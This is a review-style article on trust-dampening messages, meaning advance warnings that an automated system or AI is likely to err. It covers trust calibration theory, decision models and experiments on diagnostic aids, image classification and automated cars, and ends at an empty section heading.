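# Trust-dampening messages and the humanlike agents that deliver them

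## Over-reliance on automation and the idea of lowering trust in advance

A trust-dampening message is a warning to the user of an automated system, before any error has happened, that the system is likely to perform poorly. It is meant to make people rely on the system less where relying on it would do harm. Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators have worked for decades with machines that are nearly always right, and some have stopped checking them. The same problem arises with robots, decision aids and chatbots, where the warning may come from an agent with a name, a voice or a face. Whether such warnings work is a separate question from whether they work better or worse when the agent giving them seems human.

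In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard died or was hurt. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

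About 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB, the GPS receiver's antenna cable separated, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The receiver now marked its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the marker, so the autopilot stopped correcting for wind, current and sea without any sign of trouble. The ship ran aground more than 32 hours after leaving port. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* adds that a depth alarm would have sounded over shoals the ship crossed earlier if anyone had reset it from 0 to 3 metres. The NTSB gave the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system as the probable cause, and also faulted international standards for training and for the design of such bridges. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, the displayed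 position was presumably still close to correct. A warning then that it would soon be unreliable would have been a trust-dampening message, and the data needed to trigger it was already on board.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Lee and See open their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, with the same ship, which they say drifted for 24 hours, although the NTSB's timings imply more than 31. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Over-reliance means using a system's output when the user would have done better without it, and under-reliance means rejecting output that would have helped.

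Trust is the user's belief or attitude that a system will do its task well in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or handing over the task. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust is only one cause of reliance. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, and workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is closer to action.

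Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right, and trust calibration is how closely the user's trust matches that reliability. Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular component or mode. An officer with highly specific trust could have kept trusting the Royal Majesty's steering while doubting its reported position.

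A general warning informs users that the system makes mistakes, but not when. At best, it lowers their overall trust to the appropriate level. A specific warning identifies the conditions, or the single case, in which an error is likely, which gives users grounds for trusting the same system more in some cases than in others.

Over-reliance causes two kinds of error: following wrong advice (commission) and missing something because the system failed to flag it (omission). The Royal Majesty had elements of both, since the officers accepted a wrong position and also took the absence of an alarm as a sign that all was well. *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration* (Huang and Li, 2023), a review of research on trust in robots, describes a purer case of commission. In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout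 route. An alarm then sounded, and every participant followed the robot, including those who had just watched it lose its way. Seeing the robot do badly evidently did not stop people from relying on it in a hurry, which is a reason for caution about what a sentence of warning can achieve.

The distinction also limits where a warning can go. A warning attached to a recommendation can guard against errors of commission. Errors of omission happen when the system gives no recommendation, so there is nothing to attach a warning to, and the user needs to be told that the system's silence doesn't guarantee that nothing is wrong.

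### Dampening and repair

The idea of deliberately dampening trust comes partly from research on couples. John Gottman tracked how trust between partners changed from moment to moment, and identified ways to repair trust that was too low and dampen trust that was too high. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, applied both ideas to teams of people and robots. Their paper offers a model and a set of propositions for others to test, but reports no experiment.

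The model has four parts. The central one is relationship equity, a running balance of goodwill between two teammates. Helpful acts add to it and failures reduce it, so a team with a large balance can absorb an error that would unsettle a team without one. The second part is the joint work, including the formal or tacit agreements about who does what and who checks it. The other two parts are ways of calibrating trust. In what de Visser and colleagues call passive calibration, each member forms a view of its partner's trustworthiness and corrects that view by watching what the partner does. In active calibration, a member concludes that its partner has misjudged its trustworthiness and intervenes, using repair if the partner trusts it too little and dampening if the partner trusts it too much.

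To dampen trust at the right moment a robot has to foresee its own failures, and it will sometimes foresee them wrongly. De Visser and colleagues use the categories of signal detection theory to set out what can happen:

| | A failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot expects to fail and warns** | Hit: the user's expectations are already lower, and the robot can refer back to the warning | False alarm: the user may pay closer attention, but the robot has run itself down needlessly and may lose trust over time |
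| **The robot expects no failure** | Miss: only repair remains | Correct rejection: no special message needed |

A hit, where a warning precedes a failure, can have two separate benefits. The warning may lead the user to take over and so prevent the harm. It may instead leave the user's behaviour unchanged and only soften the disappointment afterwards, which protects the robot's reputation but does not improve the outcome. An experiment that measures trust only after the failure cannot distinguish between these benefits.

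Most of the paper's examples of dampening are things a robot might say. It can warn that it may not perform well under the current circumstances, admit low confidence in the task, list what it can't do, or ask for help. Designers can also show users what a failure looks like, or a record of past performance. De Visser and colleagues think these measures are most necessary at the start, because people tend to expect a lot from a new machine. The paper is not quite consistent about timing. In one passage, they call dampening "reactive", something to do after a lucky guess or an error nobody noticed, but the hit in the scheme above and most of the examples are advance warnings, which are trust-dampening messages in the strict sense.

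Huang and Li keep dampening as one of two pathways but rename the other, repair, "trust promoting". They argue that repair covers only trust damaged by a failure, while some people distrust a robot before it has done anything. They sort calibration methods by whether they act on the robot, the person or the situation. The dampening methods include many besides messages, for example first-hand contact with robots (which tends to lower people's estimates of how intelligent robots are) and a rule that people must decide for themselves before they see the machine's advice.

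Their evidence for warnings in advance is weaker. They cite work by Pop and colleagues in which people with high expectations calibrated their trust well when an automated aid improved and badly when it got worse, and conclude that a forewarning is effective for such people. As they present it, they infer this from how people track changes in reliability. That makes a forewarning sensible to try, but it is weak evidence that it works.

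They also suggest removing human features from a robot that people already trust too much. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, intentions or mental states to something that is not human. It is distinct from a design's human cues, such as a face, a voice or the word "I", which may prompt the attribution in one user but not another. A humanlike agent is one whose looks, voice, wording or behaviour lead people to see human qualities in it, and a machinelike agent is the same system without those cues.

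### What a trust-dampening message is not

A warning is meant to lower trust, whereas an apology is meant to raise it. Timing is a less reliable way to tell them apart. An apology normally comes after an error, but De Visser and colleagues list one that a robot holds back until it next approaches a situation like the one in which it failed. Huang and Li describe an earlier evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which this kind of delay mattered. Apologies straight after the robot's mistake had no effect, but an apology with a promise during the emergency, just before participants made a decision and when a warning would also be given, led most of them to follow the robot.

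Explanations can lower or raise trust, because the reasons given for an output may expose a mistake or make it seem plausible. Huang and Li list explanation among the main ways to dampen trust, citing an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people over-trusted a robot that gave no explanations and complied with it less when it did. They also list explanation among the ways to regain trust. A trust-dampening message has to convey that an error is likely, but it need not give reasons.

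A legal disclaimer may use the same words as a general warning, but its purpose is to settle in advance who bears the loss if the output is wrong. It can do that even if nobody reads it, whereas a trust-dampening message fails if nobody notices it. A disclaimer can still work as a general warning for a user who notices it, so the wording alone does not show which of the two a sentence is.

### Measuring the effect

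*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) divides measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones. Physiological measures include brain responses recorded while people watch a machine make errors. Most of the difficulty for research on warnings is with the self-report and behavioural measures.

To collect self-reports of trust, many researchers have written their own questionnaires or used a single question, without checking that these measure trust consistently, or at all. This makes results hard to compare across experiments. A total score may also hide changes in trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI is not a single thing and varies with the system, the person and the context. De Visser and colleagues, in their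 model of human-robot teams, divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and goodwill towards the team. A robot that warns of its own weakness could well seem less able but more honest. If a questionnaire adds the two together, the total might not change, even though the user now has a more accurate picture of the robot.

Behavioural measures record how often people agree with a system's advice, how much of the work they hand over to it, and how often they check it. Agreement is ambiguous because a user may have reached the same answer alone. Asking users for an answer both before and after the advice removes much of this doubt. Compliance can also reflect something other than trust. Huang and Li describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which 12 of 22 people, after some hesitation, obeyed a physically present robot that told them to throw books in the trash. The experimenters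 interpreted this as trust, but the participants could as easily have been acting out of politeness or doing what they guessed the experimenters wanted.

What people say about relying on automation can differ widely from what they do. In one experiment on cockpit automation, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine complied, though they maintained in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. People can also report more trust than they intend to act on. De Visser, Momen and colleagues describe people who questioned an AI agent on moral matters and rated it highly trustworthy, but had little intention of relying on it in future.

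A drop in reported trust therefore does not show that a warning has improved anyone's decisions. Users may report less trust in a system but use it as before. If they do rely on it less, the loss of trust may be undeserved, since users who turn away from a reliable system will make more mistakes. A drone experiment in the same paper shows both deserved and undeserved losses of trust. Participants supervised four aircraft whose software identified targets, and they could check the image themselves before accepting an identification. For some participants, all four aircraft were always right, while for others, one was right only 70% of the time. Only some participants in each group received information about the aircraft's accuracy.

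Participants who knew about the faulty aircraft appropriately trusted it much less than the other three. But they also trusted those three less than participants who knew that all four were sound, and they wasted effort by checking the three more often. A single question about trust in "the system" would have combined the two effects. The information was still useful, because when the fleet included a faulty aircraft, informed participants made more accurate final decisions than uninformed ones. However, they were able to inspect the image. Users who couldn't inspect it might have trusted the faulty aircraft just as little and decided no better.

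## How a warning can change what a user decides

A warning is only useful to someone who has an alternative to the system's output, such as the image in the drone experiment. To turn to that alternative, the user has to notice the warning, believe it, lower their estimate of the system's reliability, compare the new estimate with their own ability, and act on the comparison. A failure at any of these steps can leave the decision unchanged or make it worse.

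### From message to action

Researchers who study warnings about pesticides, medicines and machinery use a similar sequence. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter describe a model in which the process can stop at any stage. A warning first has to attract and hold the reader's attention. The reader then has to understand, remember and accept it, and feel motivated to comply.

Users are most likely to overlook a warning that never changes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, point to alarm fatigue, in which people who see many unfounded warnings learn to ignore them. A conspicuous signal can also fail if people misunderstand it. Bo and colleagues give the example of highlighting the words for which a language model's uncertainty was highest. The reader has to know that the colour reflects uncertainty about the choice of word, not about the claim. Even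 a clear and constant display may not be enough, as Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, found with an on-screen reliability gauge.

A user who understands a warning may still not believe it. A warning that appears under every answer can look like a legal formality, and users may trust their own experience over a warning that contradicts it. Believing a warning can also be a mistake. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes an online game in which a robot that was doing well announced that it would not identify targets accurately in the next round. The number of participants who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. The surveys were small and preliminary, but those who changed their minds were giving up good results.

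The user's estimate may also fall by the wrong amount or for the wrong cases. Suppose a system was right in 99% of tests. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) points out that this figure doesn't help the user tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the system gets wrong.

An accurate estimate of a system's reliability may not change a user's behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its actual reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This could be sensible, because someone who learns that a system is right 70% of the time should still follow it if their own guesses are right only half the time.

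### Comparing the system with oneself

Okamura and Yamada write P_auto for the system's reliability and P_trust for the user's estimate of it. Trust is excessive when P_trust is greater than P_auto and insufficient when it is smaller. P_self here is the user's own accuracy without the system, which Okamura and Yamada call P_man (for "manual").

Suppose the user has to choose between the system's answer and their own, knows P_self, and cares only about being right. It is then rational to rely on the system when P_trust is above P_self and to decide alone when it is below. A warning therefore changes the choice only if it moves P_trust across P_self. If P_self is 0.75, a warning that lowers P_trust from 0.95 to 0.80 does not change the decision, while a much weaker one that lowers it from 0.78 to 0.72 does.

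The reversal is an improvement only if P_auto is also below P_self. Okamura and Yamada use a second, narrower definition of over-trust, in which the user thinks the system is better at the task than they are when it is actually worse. By that definition, a user with a P_trust of 0.95 and a P_self of 0.75 does not over-trust a system whose P_auto is 0.82. Their trust is poorly calibrated, but correcting it would not change their decisions, because 0.82 is still higher than 0.75.

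Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, derive the same rule and test it on 545 people. Participants read transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth and could then switch to an AI's guess. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and only some participants learned its accuracy. Those who used the 20% AI without knowing its accuracy did worse than they had alone, and disclosing the figure prevented this. Disclosing the 60% figure made no difference to how much people relied on the AI. This fits the rule if most people already expected the AI to be better than they were, since only the low figure would then have moved their estimate of its accuracy across P_self.

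Under this rule, each person switches abruptly, but a group can respond gradually because P_self differs from person to person. If a warning lowers everyone's estimate of the agent's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7, it changes the decisions only of people whose own accuracy lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 100 cases, 80 ordinary and 20 hard. It is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 30% of the hard ones, while the user alone is right on 75% of each.

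| What the user does | Ordinary cases correct (of 80) | Hard cases correct (of 20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the system for everything | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Decides everything alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Relies on the system for ordinary cases only | 76 | 15 | 91 |

Over all 100 cases, P_auto is 0.82, which is higher than the P_self of 0.75, so a general warning can't raise the score if the user can't recognise the hard cases. If the warning lowers P_trust from 0.95 to 0.82, the user is perfectly calibrated but still accepts every output and gets 82 right. If it lowers P_trust below 0.75, the user rejects everything and gets 75 right, seven fewer. A user who reacts by rejecting half of the outputs at random can expect to get 78.5 right. The warning could help if it made the user look for signs of difficulty, or if the system were worse than the user overall, as the 20% AI probably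 was for many of Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants.

A specific warning that identifies the 20 hard cases leads to nine more correct answers than full reliance, because the user can lower P_trust to 0.30 for those cases and keep it at 0.95 for the rest.

### When the warnings are imperfect

No real system will identify its hard cases perfectly. Suppose it flags a share h of the hard cases and a share f of the ordinary ones, and the user decides the flagged cases alone. Taking over a hard case raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.75, a gain of 0.45. With 20 hard cases, the total gain is 9h. Taking over an ordinary case lowers the chance from 0.95 to 0.75, a loss of 0.20, and with 80 of them the total loss is 16f. The expected score is

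82 + 9h − 16f

so the warnings help only while f is below about 0.56h. A system that flags 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the ordinary ones brings the score to 87.6. If it flags half of the ordinary cases instead, the score is 81.2, slightly worse than with no warnings at all.

Ordinary cases outnumber hard ones by four to one, so at the break-even limit of 0.56h, more than two thirds of the warnings are false alarms on ordinary cases. The limit allows this many because a mistaken takeover loses less than half as much accuracy as a justified one gains. Warnings help as long as the system is less accurate than the user on the flagged cases taken together, which is the comparison between P_auto and P_self applied to the flagged group.

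The limit on f becomes much stricter as hard cases become rarer. With 5 hard cases in 100 instead of 20, f has to stay below about 0.12h, so a highly reliable system needs much more accurate warnings than a mediocre one. The formula assumes that the user acts on every flag. If they ignore half of them at random, the gain and the loss both halve, but the break-even point doesn't change.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that labelled its suggestions as high, medium or low confidence. A low-confidence label acts much like a warning. When correct suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points.

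Correct suggestions labelled as low confidence amounted to false alarms. Participants who had started with a wrong answer more often stayed wrong than switched to the correct suggestion. Such mistakes are harmful when users are often wrong on their own, and people in the pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

### Why a warning may fade

A warning affects what the user believes at the time, but the user keeps learning from what the system does. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this learning with a Beta distribution, which represents a belief about a probability. Each success adds to one parameter, α, each failure adds to the other, β, and expected trust is α / (α + β).

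Suppose that each success or failure counts as 1, and that a warning has left the user with a belief that has a mean of 0.6 and the weight of 10 observations. Then α is 6 and β is 4. After 20 correct outputs, α is 26 and the mean is 26/30, or about 0.87. A user who received no warning and started at 0.9 with the same weight rises to 29/30, or about 0.97. The difference between the two users has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10.

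The decision can revert well before that. If P_self is 0.75, the warned user's estimate reaches 0.75 after six correct outputs and passes it on the seventh, so the user relies on the system again. In the worked example, the system would get seven ordinary cases in a row right about 70% of the time. A more convincing warning lasts longer. If the belief were worth 100 observations, the estimate would take 61 correct outputs to pass 0.75.

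Each correct output is real evidence of reliability, so the user is not being careless. But it may be evidence only about ordinary cases, and a user with a single estimate of the system's reliability will apply it to hard cases too. A user who estimates hard cases separately learns little about them from 20 ordinary successes. This is a reason to expect the effects of specific warnings to last longer than those of general ones, if users do keep the estimates separate.

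How quickly a warning's effect fades also depends on what the user sees. An unnoticed error looks like a success to the user, so the effect fades faster. A user who stops using the system may get no new evidence about it, so the effect of an exaggerated warning could last indefinitely. Okamura and Yamada describe this problem, in which people need new evidence to correct their trust but may not get it until they change their behaviour.

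Counting successes and failures equally is a simplification. Guo and Yang fitted their model to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones for 100 trials, and found that most of them weighted failures more heavily than successes, though the weights varied from person to person. In their model, the starting belief eventually stops mattering, and trust settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability and on these weights. If failures count double and the system is right 82% of the time, trust settles at about 0.69. A user with a P_self of 0.75 would then reject the system even without a warning message, although it is right more often than they are. Users may also stop paying attention to the messages, as Perkins and colleagues reported after only two rounds.

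### General reluctance and better discrimination

People who accept fewer wrong outputs after a warning may have become more reluctant to accept any output, or better at telling good output from bad. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes sensitivity (d′) as the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the criterion (c) as how much evidence a person requires before deciding that a signal is present. When a user judges advice, the signal is that the advice is correct. A warning that only makes the user more reluctant to accept advice raises the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged.

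Suppose users accept 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. After a warning, they accept 60% of the correct advice and 37% of the wrong advice. The warning seems to have worked well if we look only at the wrong advice. But d′ is about 0.59 both before and after, so users are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. If the advice is right in 82 of 100 cases, they now respond appropriately about 61 times, down from 73.

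Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial answer, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was correct and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and also rely on AI too little.

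Their averages suggest that a general warning would leave such users with fewer right answers by making them more reluctant to accept the AI's advice. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with them correctly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. People ended up with the right answer in roughly 17 or 18 of these 34 cases. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 21, and always rejecting it would have given 13. But people who have already committed to an answer may be unusually hard to sway. Bo and colleagues note that experiments that show participants the advice together with the question can produce artificially high over-reliance.

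Bo and colleagues measure how often people follow advice that would improve their answer, and how often they keep their own answer when the advice would not improve it. In their experiment with 400 people, most of the changes the researchers made to a chatbot's advice tended to reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. They also divide the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and treat a higher ratio as more appropriate reliance. This ratio can mislead. In the illustration above, it rises from 1.33 to 1.62 even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. The two separate rates are more informative. A fixed disclaimer improved both of them on logical reasoning questions, which a general reluctance to follow advice could not have done, but it did not significantly improve appropriate reliance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

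### What the comparison leaves out

The model assumes that users know P_self, but they often don't. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants' confidence tended to rise more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. A user who is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will reject a system that is right 82% of the time, even if they know its exact accuracy. Lowering this user's trust in the system further doesn't help, because they lack information about their own performance.

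P_self may also be lower in the cases where the system fails. Berger and colleagues studied cases in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled a disagreement between the AI and the first person. The second person chose correctly 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. If the user in the worked example were right on only half of the hard cases, perfect flags would add four correct answers instead of nine, and warnings would help only while f was below 0.25h.

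Deciding alone takes time and effort, so a user may reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate answer to avoid it. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the user's own accuracy, P_self, by a factor γ, which is below 1 when the user would rather not do the task, for example when a driver wants to do something else. With a P_self of 0.75 and a γ of 0.8, the user keeps relying on the system until P_trust falls below 0.60. A general warning that lowers P_trust from 0.95 to 0.65 then doesn't change the decision, but a specific warning that lowers it to 0.30 for a hard case still leads the user to decide alone.

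## General warnings that the system makes mistakes

Designers can add a general warning to almost any system, because they don't have to know when it will fail. By the reasoning so far, such a warning should help users who are better at the task than the system, or who respond by checking its output more carefully. It should do little for anyone else, and may do harm. Researchers have tried such warnings with medical images, AI-generated photographs, phishing emails and automated cars.

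### A diagnostic aid with a built-in bias

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. The mixtures ranged from 80/20, which is very easy to judge, to 60/40, which takes a closer look.

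In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples while a simulated AI displayed its classification above each one. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about all ten samples of one mixture, which had 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. Vicente and Matute then showed participants 25 more samples without the AI. Five were of the mixture that the AI had misclassified, and another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so no right answer. Errors on the misclassified mixture showed how often people followed the AI's bad advice in the first phase and how far they had adopted its bias in the second.

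The task was easy. In earlier work by the same researchers, people classifying alone got 94% to 100% of samples right. P_self was therefore well above P_auto, the AI's accuracy of 83%, so any warning that led people to rely on themselves should have raised their scores.

In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute compared two ways of stating the AI's error rate to 175 university students. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which they rounded up. For the second and third experiments, they recruited 198 and 243 people online, all of whom read that recommendations from diagnostic AI can help to reduce human error. Some were also warned that AI systems "are not infallible" and may show bias or give wrong advice. The third experiment added a group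 that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

The table gives the share of samples from the misjudged mixture that each group misclassified. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
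| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students who read the error rate ("20% wrong") made the fewest mistakes, but this is weak evidence that their wording was better, because the two informed groups never differed significantly from each other. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, in the second half of the AI phase. Vicente and Matute still suggest that designers should highlight the error rate. The earlier research they summarise is divided on whether the wording matters. Lacson and colleagues found that it affected how much people used a diagnostic aid. Kim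 and Song found that both wordings lowered trust and acceptance compared with giving no figure, with no difference between the two.

The vaguer warning in the second experiment had a clearer effect, and participants who read it made significantly fewer errors across the two phases. The comparison may slightly overstate the warning's effect, because the control group had read only a sentence praising diagnostic AI. A control group that read nothing would have shown whether the warning lowered reliance or only cancelled out the praise.

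In the third experiment, the same message made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the misjudged samples and unwarned participants on 35%, compared with 4% for people working alone. After the AI was off, the gap between the warned and unwarned groups was wider but still not significant. Vicente and Matute nonetheless conclude that the warning led people to adopt less of the bias, because in this phase the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted group and the warned group did not. This is weak support, since the lack of a significant difference between the warned and unassisted groups does not show that they performed alike.

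The second and third experiments used the same message and nearly the same procedure, so pooling them is reasonable. Weighted by group size, the error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it while the AI was on, and about 14% and 26% after it was turned off. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts the first difference at a little over two standard errors and the second at about three and a half. The warning probably reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted, and it may have made them somewhat less likely to follow bad advice while the AI was on. Even so, warned participants made several times as many errors on these samples as people who had never had the AI's help.

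The larger effect after the AI had gone is puzzling if people pick up a bias by following the AI. Perhaps the warned participants still deferred to a label in front of them, but were less willing to be guided by labels they had seen earlier.

The warnings may not have worked by lowering people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, the uninformed students put the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its bad advice the most. In the second, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others. In the third, where the warning did little while the AI was on, the figures were 85% and 81%. This pattern would make sense if a warning helps mainly by getting people to look at the sample before they accept the label.

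Vicente and Matute also suspected that people would be warier of an AI that missed the disease than of one that diagnosed it in healthy patients, since a missed diagnosis seems worse. The first experiment showed a difference in that direction, but the other two, which tested the idea directly, found no significant effect. The participants were not clinicians, and the invented patients may have given them little reason to treat the two errors differently.

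None of the warnings noticeably increased errors on the samples that the AI classified correctly. Such an increase was very unlikely in this task, because anyone who ignored a correct label could still see the answer in the image. In the third experiment, people who worked alone made about two errors in the first 60 samples, while people who had the AI made nearly four, whether or not they had read the warning. People with the AI would have done best to ignore it, so the experiments can't show how much a warning worsens performance when the advice is useful.

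### Telling users to stay sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) report four experiments, with 131 participants in total, in which the advice was useful. In two, participants sorted geometric figures into two types, using a rule about colour, proportions and curvature that they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated. Each task had a laboratory version and an online version, and the three best performers received a bonus.

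Participants judged 216 images alone in a first session. In a second session, at least a day later in the laboratory versions, they judged the same images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. That chance fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72, then returned to 90% for the last 72.

Before the second session, Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI had done very well in a validation test but might still make some errors. They encouraged the comparison group to use its classifications. They told the sceptical group that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans, and that human intuition is useful for spotting even the less obvious ones. They also told this group to use the advice cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Both groups had been warned that the AI was fallible, so the experiments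 tested what an explicit call for scepticism adds to that warning.

| | Sceptical group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The last row follows from the counts that Peters and Scharlau report. There were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. If they had accepted all the advice without looking at the images, 79.7% of their answers would have been right.

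The call for scepticism hardly lowered agreement and did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. If correct advice is the signal, as in the earlier discussion of signal detection, d′ is about 1.19 for the group urged to be sceptical and 1.17 for the comparison group.

Peters and Scharlau instead used d′ to measure how well people told the two types of image apart, and they compared each person's score with and without advice. Correct advice improved d′ by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the comparison group. Wrong advice reduced it by 0.64 and 0.68, respectively. The difference between the groups was statistically credible only for correct advice. So if the instruction had any effect, it slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and did not reliably protect people from bad advice. The expected improvement appeared in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory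 version of the figures task.

This is roughly what the comparison between P_trust and P_self predicts. The average unaided d′ was 0.95, or about 68% correct for someone with no preference for either answer, while the AI was right about 80% of the time. Rejecting more of its advice at random would therefore have lowered most people's scores. Scepticism made more sense in the middle of the session, when the AI was right only about 60% of the time, but even then the two groups performed about the same.

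The first drop in quality, from 90% to 75%, made no clear difference to people's ratings, but by the end of the bad phase they reported less trust and more distrust. Neither rating recovered when the advice improved, but performance did, which suggests that people went on using the advice much as before while saying that they trusted it less. Distrust rose somewhat more in the comparison group, possibly because the sceptical group was less surprised by the failures. Reducing surprise is one of the two benefits that a warning can have when a failure follows it, but the sceptical group did not make better decisions.

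Differences between participants are consistent with this. Those who reported more trust in the AI tended to accept more of its advice, both correct and wrong. They gained more from the correct advice and lost more from the wrong advice.

Peters and Scharlau did not directly test whether participants could recognise a wrong classification. Scepticism is of little use to people who can't see what is wrong with an answer. Participants in Vicente and Matute's task could usually tell whether an answer was right by looking at the sample again, but a second look at a convincing AI-generated face may help very little.

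### Introductions to an automated car

The most important decision for the user of an automated car is often whether to watch the road. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler tested whether an introduction to the car could influence this decision. They gave one group information meant to raise trust in the car and the other information meant to lower it. *Driver Research*, a blog post by FAAC, which sells driving simulators, cites their work as a hint that tiny changes to driver training could help people rely on such cars to the right degree.

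Forty people then did another task during a simulated 17-minute highway drive in a car that drove itself but could need them to take over. The two introductions led to a medium-sized difference in reported trust, and drivers who had seen the trust-raising version spent less time looking at the road and the instruments. When an obstacle required them to take over, they did so about 1.2 seconds later on average than the other group, and their smallest time-to-collision was about 0.9 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while none of the drivers with the trust-lowering introduction did. If the two groups were the same size, the probability that all six collisions would fall in the trust-raising group by chance is about 1%.

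No group had a neutral introduction, so the experiment cannot show whether the caution prevented collisions or the encouragement caused them. This limits the result as evidence for warnings, since a simpler remedy might be to stop overselling the car.

In two harmless situations, one before the obstacle and one after it, drivers could take over but didn't need to. Körber and colleagues report that the odds of overruling the car were 3.65 to 5 times higher among the drivers whose trust they had raised. This is hard to interpret, because needless takeovers would be a sign of under-reliance and should have been more common among the drivers with less trust. It also fits badly with the higher-trust drivers' lower attention to the road. It is therefore unclear whether the cautious introduction led to under-reliance.

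The experiment does show one way general warnings can work that the image tasks could not reveal. An introduction can change how often people look up while the system is silent, so it may offer some protection against errors of omission. A driver who checks the road and finds nothing wrong loses only a few seconds from another task, whereas a user who rejects good advice ends up with a worse answer.

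### When a warning raises trust

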